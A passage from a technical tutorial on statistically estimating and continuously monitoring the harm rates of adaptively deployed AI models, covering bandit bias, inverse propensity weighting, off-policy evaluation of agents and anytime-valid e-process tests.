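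In two-sided tests, the excess on one side offsets the shortfall on the other, so the error is smaller. An analyst who needs a one-sided test can move the rejection threshold by the expected bias, but that requires knowing how many versions are tied for best. When several versions look similar in the log, the analyst may not be able to tell whether they are exactly tied.

An operator can also reduce the bias by making the algorithm explore more, but the algorithm then uses worse versions more often. The resulting loss, called regret, is here the number of extra harms compared with always using the best version. Within the UCB family, regret grows as $\Gamma^2$ while the standardised bias falls as $1/\Gamma$, so in a very long run, halving the standardised bias roughly quadruples the regret. In the example with harm rates of 10%, 10% and 15%, UCB1 causes about 420 extra harms in a million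 requests. Halving the standardised bias would raise that to about 1,300, which is closer to triple than quadruple because a million requests is too few for the long-run scaling to hold accurately. Few operators could justify about 880 more harms for a slightly better estimate, particularly when the bias is already much smaller than the standard error.

### The harm rate of a system that keeps learning

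So far the estimand has been the harm rate of a single version. An operator deciding whether to deploy the same learning system elsewhere needs a different number, the harm rate to expect from the whole system as it learns. Praharaj and colleagues define it, in terms of rewards, as

$$\theta_T = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} Y_t\Big],$$

where the expectation covers both the outcomes and the algorithm's choices over $T$ requests. If $Y_t$ is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, $\theta_T$ is the average harm rate across many hypothetical deployments. The plain average from one deployment is an unbiased estimate of it, because $\theta_T$ is by definition that average's expected value. The trouble is with the interval.

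If a system chooses between two versions with harm rates of 1% and 2%, and locks onto the safer one early in 80% of deployments and the riskier one in the other 20%, then $\theta_T$ is about 1.2%. After 100,000 requests, a typical interval runs from 0.94% to 1.06% if the deployment locked onto the safer version, and from 1.91% to 2.09% if it locked onto the riskier one. Neither interval contains 1.2%, and more data would only narrow them, because the standard error measures variation between requests within one deployment but not variation between deployments.

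Praharaj and colleagues show the problem in less extreme conditions. They simulated three arms with mean rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 and normal noise, in 20,000 runs of 100 rounds each. Under both Thompson sampling and ε-greedy, the distribution of the usual t-statistic (the average reward minus its expected value, divided by the estimated standard error) differed from the t-distribution enough to produce significantly too many false positives.

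Their solution, Bandit Simulation for Inference, uses the log to build a simulator and reruns the learning algorithm inside it. For yes-or-no harms, it works as follows:

1. Estimate each version's harm rate, $\hat\mu_a$, from the log.
2. Simulate a deployment. The algorithm picks a version, the simulator draws a harm with probability $\hat\mu_a$, and the algorithm updates its choices, until $T$ requests have passed.
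3. Repeat this many times (20,000 in the experiments). The average harm rate over all the simulated deployments is the estimate $\hat\theta_T$.
4. Use the same simulations to calculate how much $\hat\theta_T$ would change if each $\hat\mu_a$ were slightly different.
5. Combine these sensitivities with the uncertainty in the $\hat\mu_a$ to get a confidence interval.

The sensitivity in the fourth step is

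$$\frac{\partial\theta_T}{\partial\mu_a} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(A_t=a)\left(1+\frac{Y_t-\mu_a}{\mu_a(1-\mu_a)}\sum_{s>t}Y_s\right)\right].$$

The 1 in the inner bracket is the direct effect, through which a version that handles 30% of requests contributes 0.3 to the sensitivity. The other term is the effect on later choices. If a version causes harm more often, for example, the algorithm may abandon it sooner, which changes how much harm follows.

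When the log was collected under a fixed rule, the interval is $\hat\theta_T$ plus or minus 1.96 times the combined standard error. After adaptive collection, the method computes each $\hat\mu_a$ with propensity-based weights, and the interval must be wider to guarantee coverage. With three versions, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.80.

The method needs an algorithm that can run in simulation, but the algorithm doesn't have to be stable. If the log is adaptive, the logging policy must keep exploring. The simplest sufficient condition is that every version's propensity stays above some fixed minimum. Outcomes for each version must also be independent and come from a distribution that doesn't change over time, so a shift in users or in the difficulty of requests would undermine the simulator. The distribution is easy to choose for yes-or-no harms, because a single rate describes them completely.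 For other outcomes, the paper uses a normal approximation and bounds its error by twice the algorithm's worst-case regret per round. The intervals in the paper's experiments don't include an allowance for this error.

Praharaj and colleagues tested 90% intervals over 1,000 repetitions of each experiment, mostly with 500 rounds per deployment. The outcomes were normally distributed, yes-or-no, or spread between 0 and 1. Their intervals achieved the stated coverage, while standard alternatives often fell well short. The narrower version of their interval also did well on adaptive logs, where it has no proven guarantee. The new intervals were generally wider than the alternatives, except on logs collected under a fixed rule. The researchers also simulated a phone survey in Uganda, using published cooperation rates of 63.4%, 76.6% and 72.2% under three incentive schemes. Their intervals again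 had accurate coverage, and all the alternatives fell significantly short.

None of these tests involved rare outcomes. If a version caused no harm in the log, its fitted rate is zero, so it never causes harm in the simulator. The formula for the uncertainty in that rate also gives zero. An interval built this way could look very precise only because the log was too short to contain a harm.

### Rare harms

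For a rare harm, counting noise usually matters more than bias. Suppose two versions each cause harm in one of every 10,000 requests, and UCB1 splits 200,000 requests between them. Each version handles about 100,000 requests and should cause about ten harms. The number of harms has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the standard error of the estimated rate is about 32% of the true rate. If an analyst observes exactly ten harms, a standard 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.48 to 1.84 per 10,000.

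Wang and colleagues' formula gives a bias of 0.06% of the true rate, or about six thousandths of one harm. Counting noise is roughly 500 times larger. The bias is this small because UCB1 barely reacts to such rare events. Its margin at the end of the run is about 1.6 percentage points, while the harm rate is 0.01%, so a version whose harm average is one standard error too high loses only about 0.2% of its traffic. UCB1 therefore does almost nothing to steer users away from a version with a rare but serious fault.

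The bias can be about as large as the counting noise when the rule for assigning traffic reacts sharply to a few harms. Suppose the operator pilots each of two versions on 10,000 requests, with one expected harm each, then sends the remaining 180,000 requests to the version with fewer harms, or splits them equally after a tie. Each version's measured harm rate would then average 1.29 per 10,000, although the true rate is 1. This 29% bias is close to the 32% counting noise for 100,000 requests. Most of it comes from versions that had a bad pilot and received no more traffic, so their measured rates stayed high. If the losing version kept 10% of the later traffic, the bias would fall to 9%.

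The covariance identity from the previous section gives a general limit. Since a correlation can't exceed one,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_k]-\mu_k\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{SD}(\hat\mu_k)\times\frac{\mathrm{SD}(N_k)}{\mathbb{E}[N_k]}.$$

The bias is at most the estimate's standard deviation if the number of requests varies between runs by no more than its average. In the rare-harm example, that variation is about 0.3% of the average under UCB1 and 75% under the pilot rule.

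The bias from adaptivity can still exceed the noise when someone averages harm rates from many deployments, because averaging reduces the noise but leaves the bias unchanged. Under the pilot rule, one version's estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.73 per 10,000, which is larger than its bias of 0.29. The average of 100 such estimates has a standard error of 0.07, about a quarter of the bias, so an ordinary 95% interval would almost always miss the true rate. Pooling the counts, the remedy from the previous section, avoids this bias.

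## Correcting the log by reweighting

Pooling recovers the harm rate of the requests that a version handled, but it can't show how the assistant would have done on the hard requests it passed to a person. An analyst can often estimate that too, if the log records the probability of each choice, called its propensity. The standard method, inverse propensity weighting (IPW), weights each logged outcome by one divided by the propensity of the choice that led to it. An answer that the assistant had a 10% chance of giving counts ten times, because for each such answer there were about nine similar requests it handed off.

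Let $e_t$ be the propensity of the action under study, here answering, on request $t$. It can depend on the request and on everything that happened earlier. Over $T$ requests, the IPW estimate of the harm rate from always taking action $a$ is

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf{1}(A_t=a)}{e_t}\,Y_t.$$

Given the history $H_t$, the assistant takes the action with probability $e_t$, so each term has the expected value

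$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}(A_t=a)}{e_t}\,Y_t \,\Big|\, H_t\right] = \frac{e_t}{e_t}\,\mathbb{E}[Y_t(a)\mid H_t] = \mathbb{E}[Y_t(a)\mid H_t].$$

The propensity cancels, even if earlier harms changed it. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) explains that IPW is unbiased because it divides by $T$, which is fixed in advance, while the simple average divides by a count that depends on earlier results.

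In the hand-off example, the assistant answered easy requests with propensity 0.9 and caused 36 harms, and answered hard ones with propensity 0.1 and caused 10. The weighted total is

$$\frac{36}{0.9}+\frac{10}{0.1} = 40 + 100 = 140 \text{ harms per 10,000 requests},$$

or 1.4%, the harm rate of answering everything. For a target policy that sometimes hands off, the weight is the target policy's probability of the action divided by the propensity. The proposal to answer every easy request and half of the hard ones gives hard answers a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the total is 40 + 50 = 90 harms, or 0.9%.

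### The price in precision

The estimate of 140 harms has a standard error of about 32, so a 95% interval for the harm rate runs from roughly 0.8% to 2.0%. If the assistant had answered all 10,000 requests, the standard error would have been under 12. About 96% of the variance comes from the hard requests, where each logged harm adds ten to the estimate. The estimate for the more modest proposal has a standard error of only 17, because that policy is closer to the one that produced the log.

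**Self-normalised weights.** If the assistant happens to answer 220 hard requests instead of 200, plain IPW counts them as 2,200 instead of 2,000. Self-normalised weighting partly corrects for this by dividing the weighted harms by the sum of the weights instead of by $T$. It adds a small bias because the divisor is random again. When the analyst counts rare harms, the correction hardly matters, since nearly all the noise comes from the number of harms. It matters much more if the analyst counts safe outcomes and subtracts their rate from one. Plain IPW then has a standard error of 135 per 10,000, because almost every heavily weighted answer is safe and adds to the total. The self-normalised estimate is the same whichever outcome the analyst counts.

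Analysts often cap large weights, which is called clipping. In the example, a cap of 5 cuts the standard error to 17 but also lowers the expected total from 140 to 90, which is the correct total for a policy of answering half the hard requests rather than all of them. If outcomes are coded as 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, capping plain IPW weights can lower the estimated harm rate but never raise it, so a safety analyst should also report the uncapped figure.

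**An outcome model.** Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) starts from a prediction $\hat m_t$ of the harm on each request and uses the weighted outcomes only to correct it:

$$\hat\Gamma_t = \hat m_t + \frac{\mathbf{1}(A_t=a)}{e_t}\,(Y_t-\hat m_t).$$

The average of these scores is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the propensities are correct and each prediction uses only earlier data. The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts individual outcomes. Using the exact harm rates of easy and hard requests as predictions barely helps here. If a tenth of the hard requests carried all the risk, each with a 50% chance of harm, and the model could also identify those requests, the standard error would fall to about 24.

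| Estimate of the harm from answering everything | Expected harms per 10,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IPW | 140 | 32.2 |
| Self-normalised IPW | about 140 | 31.9 |
| IPW with weights capped at 5 | 90 | 17.1 |
| AIPW, model knows each type's harm rate | 140 | 31.5 |
| Count after actually answering everything | 140 | 11.6 |

The restriction to earlier data matters in practice. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, simulated a trial with 2,000 participants and used a random forest, a flexible machine-learning model, to predict outcomes. When they fitted it to all the data, including the outcomes it was supposed to help correct, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 68.7% of the time. When they used predictions based only on earlier participants, the intervals contained it 96.5% of the time. Adjustment also cut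 the mean squared error, which combines bias and noise, from 0.023 to about 0.003, but a measured characteristic largely determined the outcome in that simulation, and rare harms seldom have such a good predictor.

### Why the weighted estimate may not be normal

An unbiased estimate can still lack a valid confidence interval. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a two-stage trial of two identical versions. Each version gets 50% of the traffic in the first half, and the one with the better average gets 90% in the second. In their simulations, IPW removed the simple average's bias, but its estimates did not follow a normal distribution.

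This happens because the estimate's precision depends on early luck. With outcomes of mean zero and variance one, as in the simulation, each term has variance $1/e_t$. A version that does well early has an average variance per term of (1/0.5 + 1/0.9)/2 = 1.56, while one that does badly has (1/0.5 + 1/0.1)/2 = 6. Estimates from unlucky runs are about twice as spread out, and mixing the two kinds of run produces heavy tails. A longer trial doesn't help, because the two variances keep the same ratio. The tails get heavier still if the algorithm lets a propensity fall towards zero, since at a propensity of 0.001 one harm counts a thousand times.

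Hadad and colleagues solve this by giving each AIPW score a second weight, $h_t$, chosen before the outcome is known:

$$\hat Q^h = \frac{\sum_t h_t\,\hat\Gamma_t}{\sum_t h_t}.$$

The variance of the numerator is roughly proportional to $\sum_t h_t^2/e_t$. For the estimate to be approximately normal once divided by its standard error, this sum must be nearly the same in every run. The method makes it exactly the same by treating it as a budget of one. Before each request, the analyst uses past data to choose what fraction $\lambda_t$ of the remaining budget to spend on it:

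$$\frac{h_t^2}{e_t} = \Big(1-\sum_{s<t}\frac{h_s^2}{e_s}\Big)\lambda_t, \qquad \lambda_T = 1.$$

The simplest choice allots the same amount to every request, which gives $h_t = \sqrt{e_t/T}$. An outcome with propensity 0.1 then counts about 3.2 times as much as one that was certain to be recorded, instead of ten times as much. In the two-stage trial, the estimate from an unlucky run has a standard deviation of $1.95/\sqrt{T}$, compared with $2.45/\sqrt{T}$ under plain IPW. The unlucky run's estimate is still less precise than a lucky run's, but the analyst can see this from the weights and widen the interval.

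A second scheme, "two-point allocation", also uses a forecast of the version's later traffic. The forecast is an average of two cases, weighted according to the current propensity. In one, the version keeps nearly all the traffic, and in the other, its propensity falls as fast as the method allows. For a neglected version, this scheme uses more of the budget early, while the propensity is still high, so later outcomes with very large inverse propensities have less influence.

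Both schemes require the propensity to stay above a constant times $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ below 1. This rules out the algorithms that minimise regret most aggressively, because they use inferior versions less often than that. The divisor $\sum_t h_t$ is random, so the estimate has a small bias, which disappears in long runs.

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on three arms whose true means were equal, slightly different or very different. Thompson sampling chose the arms, with a minimum propensity of $\tfrac13 t^{-0.7}$. They repeated each experiment 100,000 times, with up to 100,000 rounds per run. When the arms were equal or close, ordinary intervals around the simple average contained the true mean far too rarely. The AIPW estimate without the extra weights was unbiased, but its errors were large and its intervals wide. Both weighting schemes gave roughly correct coverage, and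 two-point allocation had the smaller errors. The simple average often had a lower mean squared error than any of the AIPW estimates, especially when the arms were very different, so an analyst who wants only a single best guess may not need the weights.

The normal approximation still worked when the arms were very different and the worst one received only about 50 of the 100,000 rounds. But the outcomes in these experiments were continuous. A version that causes harm in 1% of requests has a 61% chance of causing none in 50, and if it causes none, no choice of weights can correct the estimate.

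### When harm rates drift

The adaptive weights rely on the assumption that every request comes from the same population. Li and Zhao drop this assumption. They treat the outcome each request would have under each version as fixed, so the only randomness is in which version the system chose. IPW and AIPW remain unbiased for the average outcome over the requests that arrived, even if users or tasks changed over time.

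The extra weights can fail under such drift. Suppose a version's harm rate is 1% in the first half of a month and 3% in the second, so the average is 2%. Halfway through, the algorithm cuts the version's propensity from 50% to 10%. IPW gives 2% on average. The weights proportional to $\sqrt{e_t}$ give 1.6%, because they give less weight to the later, riskier requests. Dividing harms by requests gives 1.3%.

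Li and Zhao found the same problem in a simulation of 200 units whose outcomes rose steadily over time. The algorithm moved towards the second of two arms after the first 50 units. The true difference between the arms was about 100. The reweighted method overstated it by 17, while the IPW estimate was off by less than 1 on average.

Plain IPW needs more exploration than the adaptive weights do. For bounded outcomes, Li and Zhao's conditions for a normal approximation allow propensities to fall almost as fast as $t^{-1/2}$, while the adaptive weights allow almost $t^{-1}$. The propensities must also either stabilise or depend only on fairly recent data, and the two-stage trial's propensities do neither. In another simulation of 200 units, Li and Zhao varied how quickly the less favoured arm's propensity fell. Their 95% intervals covered the truth 94.9% of the time when it had fallen to 20%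 by the last unit, and 94.5% when it had fallen to 7%. Coverage dropped to 88.6% at 2.5% and to 75.4% at 0.85%, even though the intervals had become nearly three times as wide as at 20%.

An operator whose users and tasks change from week to week should therefore use IPW or AIPW without adaptive weights, and keep the minimum propensity well above zero. If the population is stable but the algorithm now rarely selects a version, adaptive weights are the better choice.

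### Changing how the data are collected

Nie and colleagues tested two corrections that don't weight by propensity. The simpler one uses held-out data. Each time the algorithm picks a version, the system runs it on two requests. The algorithm learns only from the first, and the analyst estimates the harm rate only from the second. The average of the second set is unbiased because its outcomes never influence which version the algorithm picks. This works with any selection rule, including a deterministic one, but it leaves half the data out of the estimate.

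The other correction, conditional maximum likelihood, uses all the data and adjusts for the selection rule. An ordinary likelihood is the probability of the observed outcomes for given true means. The conditional likelihood is their probability given both those means and the exact sequence of arms the algorithm chose. Conditioning on that sequence raises the estimated mean of an arm that the algorithm dropped because of poor early results. The calculation fails when the selection rule is deterministic, because a tiny change in an average can then change which arm is chosen. The algorithm must therefore add random noise to its scores while it collects data.

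Nie and colleagues compared the methods in short runs of 8 to 40 rounds, with two or five arms:

| Method | Effect on bias | Mean squared error, compared with the simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Removes it | 101–135% |
| Conditional maximum likelihood | Leaves 1.6–18% of it | 40–99% |
| Propensity weighting (ε-greedy only) | Removes it | 244–399% |

Conditional maximum likelihood looks best, cutting the mean squared error by about 99% in runs of 1,000 rounds under the greedy rule. Some of this gain probably comes from the noise that the researchers added rather than from the likelihood. The true means in the two-arm experiment were 1.0 and 0.75, and with that much noise, an algorithm that already knew them would pick the better arm only 56% of the time. Splitting 1,000 rounds almost evenly would by itself remove more than 99% of the simple average's error, because that error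 comes mostly from arms that the greedy rule abandons after a few samples. An operator who copied this setting would give up much of the benefit of adapting and send more users to the more harmful version.

Neither correction works on an existing log, because both change how the system collects data. Conditional maximum likelihood also requires assuming a distribution for the outcomes.

### Deterministic rules and unrecorded propensities

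Reweighting can correct an existing log only if the log records the propensities or makes it possible to work them out, positivity holds for the target policy, and no unrecorded variable influenced both the action and the outcome.

Suppose half of the hard requests carry a 2% risk of harm and half an 8% risk, and the assistant can tell them apart. It answers 18% of the safer ones and 2% of the riskier ones, which is still 10% overall. On average it causes 5.2 harms among 2,000 hard requests. An analyst who knows only that the assistant answers 10% of hard requests will estimate 52 harms, when answering them all would cause 100. With the propensity that the assistant actually used for each request, the estimate is 3.6/0.18 + 1.6/0.02 = 100. A propensity saved at the moment of choice automatically reflects whatever information the system used. (A person who chooses which model to use leaves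 no such number, a problem for comparisons between models.)

Positivity fails completely under a deterministic rule, such as answering only when the model's confidence exceeds 80%, because every propensity is either one or zero. UCB1 is also deterministic, since its past data fully determine its next choice unless there is a tie. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) describes deterministic logging as the extreme case of missing support, and its method has to rely on randomness in users' clicks instead. When the logging policy is random and only the target policy is deterministic, positivity can hold, and the problem is noise rather than missing information, as *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) points out. The simplest protection is to add some randomness before logging begins, although *Logging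 Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) warns that choosing actions uniformly at random leads the system to take many undesirable ones.

A common diagnostic can miss a positivity failure. The effective sample size is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of logged outcome $i$. It equals the number of outcomes if all weights are equal, and falls towards one if a single weight dominates. For the assistant it is about 3,460 out of 7,400 answers. Even that is too optimistic here, because the harms are concentrated among the heavily weighted answers. The estimate of 140 is only as precise as a direct count from about 1,300 requests.

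If the assistant had answered no hard requests, every weight would be 1/0.9 and the effective sample size would be 7,200 out of 7,200, even though the log would contain nothing about hard requests. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also warns that a high effective sample size doesn't guarantee coverage of what the target policy does. For a policy of answering everything, a better check is whether the weights add up to about 10,000, the number of requests. Here they would add up to 8,000. Self-normalised weighting would hide the shortfall because it divides by that sum.

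Commercial systems often have no propensities to record. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes advertising at Meta, where several ranking models, an auction, filters and business rules together decide which advert a user sees. The final choice has no well-defined probability to log. A chatbot that passes each request through a router, a cache and a safety filter could have the same problem.

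Malmir and colleagues instead train a model to predict the outcome of each advert, then apply each candidate policy to past users and average the predictions. Such a model can be badly wrong about adverts that the old system rarely showed. They therefore train a classifier to tell which policy produced a pairing of user and advert, and use it to give more weight to logged examples that resemble the candidates' choices. This reweighting improved their selection of policies in simulation and on production traffic. Reweighting can't supply data missing from the log, so they also estimate how much of a candidate's traffic would involve cases that the log covers poorly. If the share is too large, they recommend a live randomised test.

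### Propensities estimated afterwards

If the log doesn't record propensities, an analyst can try to estimate them from it. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) notes that propensity estimates that are right on average can still give the wrong answer, because the weight is one divided by the estimate. Suppose the true propensity for hard requests is 0.1, and the analyst's estimate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. The weight is then either 20 or 6.7, which averages 13.3 instead of 10, so the estimated number of hard-case harms averages 133 instead of 100.

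Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, reweighted the log of a deployed chatbot. The coach analysed data from users' wearable devices and could run code, search the web or send an email. Seven students used it for 350 turns and rated 280 of them. Ozolcer and Bae wanted to know what would happen if the coach always used a tool, never used one, or followed one of two rules for deciding. The system had not logged its propensities, so they trained classifiers to predict its tool choice, including no tool, and whether its reply would be concise or detailed. They multiplied the two predicted probabilities and capped the resulting weights at 50. They then used self-normalised weights to estimate tool performance and AIPW to estimate user ratings.

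Always using a tool had the highest combined score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 for never using one. But results differed greatly between users. For people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered both tool performance and satisfaction.

These results are weak evidence about the coach. The seven users fell into four groups, so the harmed group may have been one or two people, and the paper gives no intervals for the groups. The ranking also depends on how the researchers combined the outcomes. Always using a tool scored worse than never using one on the unweighted measure of performance (0.229 against 0.328) and slightly worse on satisfaction. It scored better only on a total that weighted the components by each user's health literacy.

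The propensities add further uncertainty. The classifier for tool use had a calibration error of 0.157, meaning that its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. An error of that size could turn a true propensity of 0.20 into an estimate of 0.36 or 0.04, changing a weight of 5 to 2.8 or 25. The classifier for style had a smaller error of 0.050. The researchers acknowledge that reconstructed propensities can bias the results, and cite the low rate of capping, at most 0.29% of turns (about one in 350), as a sign of stability. But with so few turns, one turn with a weight of 50 could noticeably move the estimate.

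Ozolcer and Bae also treat each turn as a separate decision and don't claim that their estimate is unbiased for whole conversations. Saving the coach's real propensities would have removed the calibration problem, but not the shortage of users.

### Long agent runs

To estimate the harm rate of an agent's whole runs under a new policy, an analyst has to multiply the weights from every step:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(A_t\mid H_t)}{b_t(A_t\mid H_t)}.$$

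Small differences per step build up quickly. If each ratio is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average weight stays at 1, but the effective sample size falls to about 1% of the number of runs after 20 steps and to about one run in 70,000 after 50.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this the "curse of horizon" and gives the example of a log produced by random choices. With two options at each of 20 steps, only about one run in a million matches a given deterministic policy at every step, and that run gets a weight of about a million. But a moderately large log may still contain plenty of information about each individual step. Some methods therefore weight each pairing of situation and action, instead of the whole history, by comparing how often the two policies would reach it. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) uses this approach, which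 avoids the long product. The analyst still has to estimate those frequencies, and collecting more runs doesn't help with pairings that the logging policy never reaches.

The product is even longer for generated text, because a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) with some probability, and the weight for a whole reply is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Developers commonly apply a ratio to each token separately when training language models, as *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes. This approximation makes training more stable but doesn't give an unbiased harm rate.

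Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tested reweighting on four agent benchmarks covering question answering, science tasks, household tasks and online shopping. They used logs from one language model to evaluate another, and the weights of whole runs spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. They then compared each method's ranking of policies with the true ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for the reverse order. Plain importance weighting averaged −0.61 over six comparisons, and a method that added an outcome model averaged −0.15. Self-normalised weighting averaged 0.48, but the researchers attribute its apparent successes to ties created when tiny weights were rounded to zero. The weighted methods failed even though they used the logging model's exact probabilities.

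Liu and colleagues propose instead training a simulator of the environment on the log and running the new agent inside it. The simulator's average rank correlation was 0.82, but five of the six comparisons involved only five policies each, mostly one agent with different amounts of random behaviour mixed in. They also caution that a good ranking doesn't show that the predicted values are accurate, so the simulator might identify the safer of two agents without giving a usable harm rate for either.

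For single replies, it is often simpler to run the new model on a random sample of logged prompts and pay experts to grade the results, which requires no weights. *Causal Judge Evaluation* notes that generating text is cheap and that expert grading is the expensive part. Experts can judge whether a reply is dangerous, but they can't observe what the user would have done after reading it.

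## Martingale methods for continuous monitoring

Operators usually check a dashboard every day and act when it looks bad, but ordinary tests are valid only for a single analysis after a number of requests fixed in advance. Suppose an assistant causes harm in exactly 1% of requests, and a team tests after each of the first 100 requests whether the rate is above 1%. An exact binomial test with a nominal 5% error rate then gives at least one false alarm about 11% of the time. This error rate rises as testing continues, and Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that continuous checking is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

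Martingale methods keep the error rate at 5% no matter how often the team checks the data. They also remain valid when the system shifts traffic in response to earlier harms.

### Why the system's choices don't spoil the calculation

Let $Y_t$ be 1 if request $t$ ends in harm and 0 otherwise. Once the system has chosen its action $A_t$, but before the outcome arrives, the probability of harm is $p_t = \mathbb{E}[Y_t \mid H_t, A_t]$. The deviation $Y_t - p_t$ is therefore zero on average, whatever happened earlier. Adding up the deviations gives a running total $D_t = \sum_{s \le t}(Y_s - p_s)$ with

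$$\mathbb{E}[D_t \mid H_t] = D_{t-1}.$$

A process with this property, that its expected next value equals its present value, is called a martingale. The system can use every earlier result to choose its next action. If it drops a version after a harm, $p_t$ changes, but the next deviation is measured from the new $p_t$ and still averages zero. Likewise, a gambler who moves between fair tables after each loss has an expected gain of zero. The argument holds as long as the system chooses each action before its outcome occurs. Wald's identity held for adaptive data for the same reason.

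The total $D_t$ can drift a long way in either direction, so a useful guarantee needs a martingale that can't fall below zero. Ville's inequality says that if such a process $M_t$ starts at 1, then

$$P\big(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\big) \le \alpha.$$

$M_t$ is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with £1, plays fair games and can't go into debt. If the gambler quits on reaching £20, the expected final wealth is at most £1, so the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. The same bound holds if $M_t$ is a supermartingale, whose expected next value is at most its current value.

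### Betting against a 1% harm rate

An e-process turns this into a test. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of an e-process is at most 1 at whatever moment the team stops. Take the hypothesis that every action the system chooses has a harm probability of at most 1%, and bet against it as if the probability were 3%:

$$E_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}\left(\frac{0.03}{0.01}\right)^{Y_s}\left(\frac{0.97}{0.99}\right)^{1-Y_s}.$$

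Each harm multiplies the evidence by 3, and each harmless case multiplies it by about 0.98. If an action's true harm probability is 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 1, and for safer actions it is lower. The expected value of the evidence therefore doesn't grow under the hypothesis that every action's harm probability is at most 1%, whichever actions the system picks.

Five harms in 100 requests give $3^5 \times 0.98^{95} \approx 35$, which is above 20, the threshold for a 5% error rate, so the team can reject the hypothesis. It could also have done so earlier, because the evidence crosses 20 if the third harm comes by request 17, the fourth by request 72 or the fifth by request 127. Being able to look at any time requires more evidence. At request 100 this test needs five harms, while a single test planned in advance for that point would have needed only four.

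The 3% bet affects how quickly the test works but not whether it is valid. The evidence takes about 260 requests on average to reach 20 if the true rate is 3%, and about 1,700 if it is 2%. Below about 1.8%, the evidence tends to shrink even if the hypothesis is false. A team that doesn't know which rate to bet on can split its initial £1 among several, or adjust the bet as results come in, as long as it sets each bet before seeing the outcome.

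The result also depends on which cases the test includes. The assistant from the hand-off example causes harm in 0.62% of its answers overall, so a test on all its answers will probably never raise an alarm. It causes harm in 5% of hard cases, and the same test restricted to its answers to hard cases would raise an alarm after about 100 of them on average.

To gather evidence of safety, the team can reverse the bet and test the hypothesis that the harm rate is at least 1% by betting on a rate of 0.2%. Each harmless request then multiplies the evidence by 1.008, and each harm divides it by 5. The evidence reaches 20 after 373 harmless requests in a row, and each harm along the way means about 200 more harmless requests are needed. Rejecting the hypothesis shows that the rate is below 1% only if the rate is constant. If the rate varies, rejection shows only that some requests carried less than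 a 1% risk.

The same kind of evidence can accumulate within a single agent run. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses scores that a separate model gives to each of an agent's steps. After every step, it calculates the ratio between the probability of the scores so far in a failing run and their probability in a successful one. If these probabilities were known exactly, the ratio would be a martingale for successful runs, and it would accumulate evidence of failure fastest among all e-processes. In practice, the method has to estimate the ratio, so Ville's threshold no longer guarantees the error rate. It instead sets the threshold using the highest estimated ratio from each run in a sample of successful runs. The sample must contain at least 59 runs to give 95% confidence that at most 5% of successful runs will trigger an alarm. On one of six datasets, stopping flagged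 runs early preserved up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

### Confidence sequences and what they cost

Each test covers only one harm rate. To get an interval, the team runs a separate e-process against every possible rate and keeps the rates whose evidence has not reached 20. The resulting series of intervals is a 95% confidence sequence. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* that a confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every sample size at once, while an ordinary interval has a 95% chance of containing it at one preset sample size.

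For a version with a constant harm rate, one suitable e-process against a candidate rate $p$, after $S$ harms in $n$ requests, is

$$E_n(p) = \int_0^1 \frac{q^S(1-q)^{n-S}}{p^S(1-p)^{n-S}}\,w(q)\,dq,$$

where $w(q)$ spreads the initial stake over all possible alternatives $q$. With $w(q) = 99(1-q)^{98}$, which favours low rates and has a mean of 1%, the intervals compare with ordinary ones as follows:

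| Record | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harms in 1,000 | 0.48% to 1.83% | 0.34% to 2.21% | 1.4 |
| 100 harms in 10,000 | 0.81% to 1.21% | 0.71% to 1.36% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 harms in 100,000 | 0.94% to 1.06% | 0.89% to 1.12% | 1.8 |

The team would need between two and three and a half times as many requests to make the confidence sequence as narrow as the ordinary interval. This ratio keeps rising because the sequence must remain valid over more and more looks at the data. An ordinary interval's width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the best possible confidence sequence's in proportion to $\sqrt{\log\log n/n}$. Waudby-Smith and colleagues built sequences that achieve this rate, but found that another construction with a slightly worse theoretical rate gave much tighter intervals in practice.

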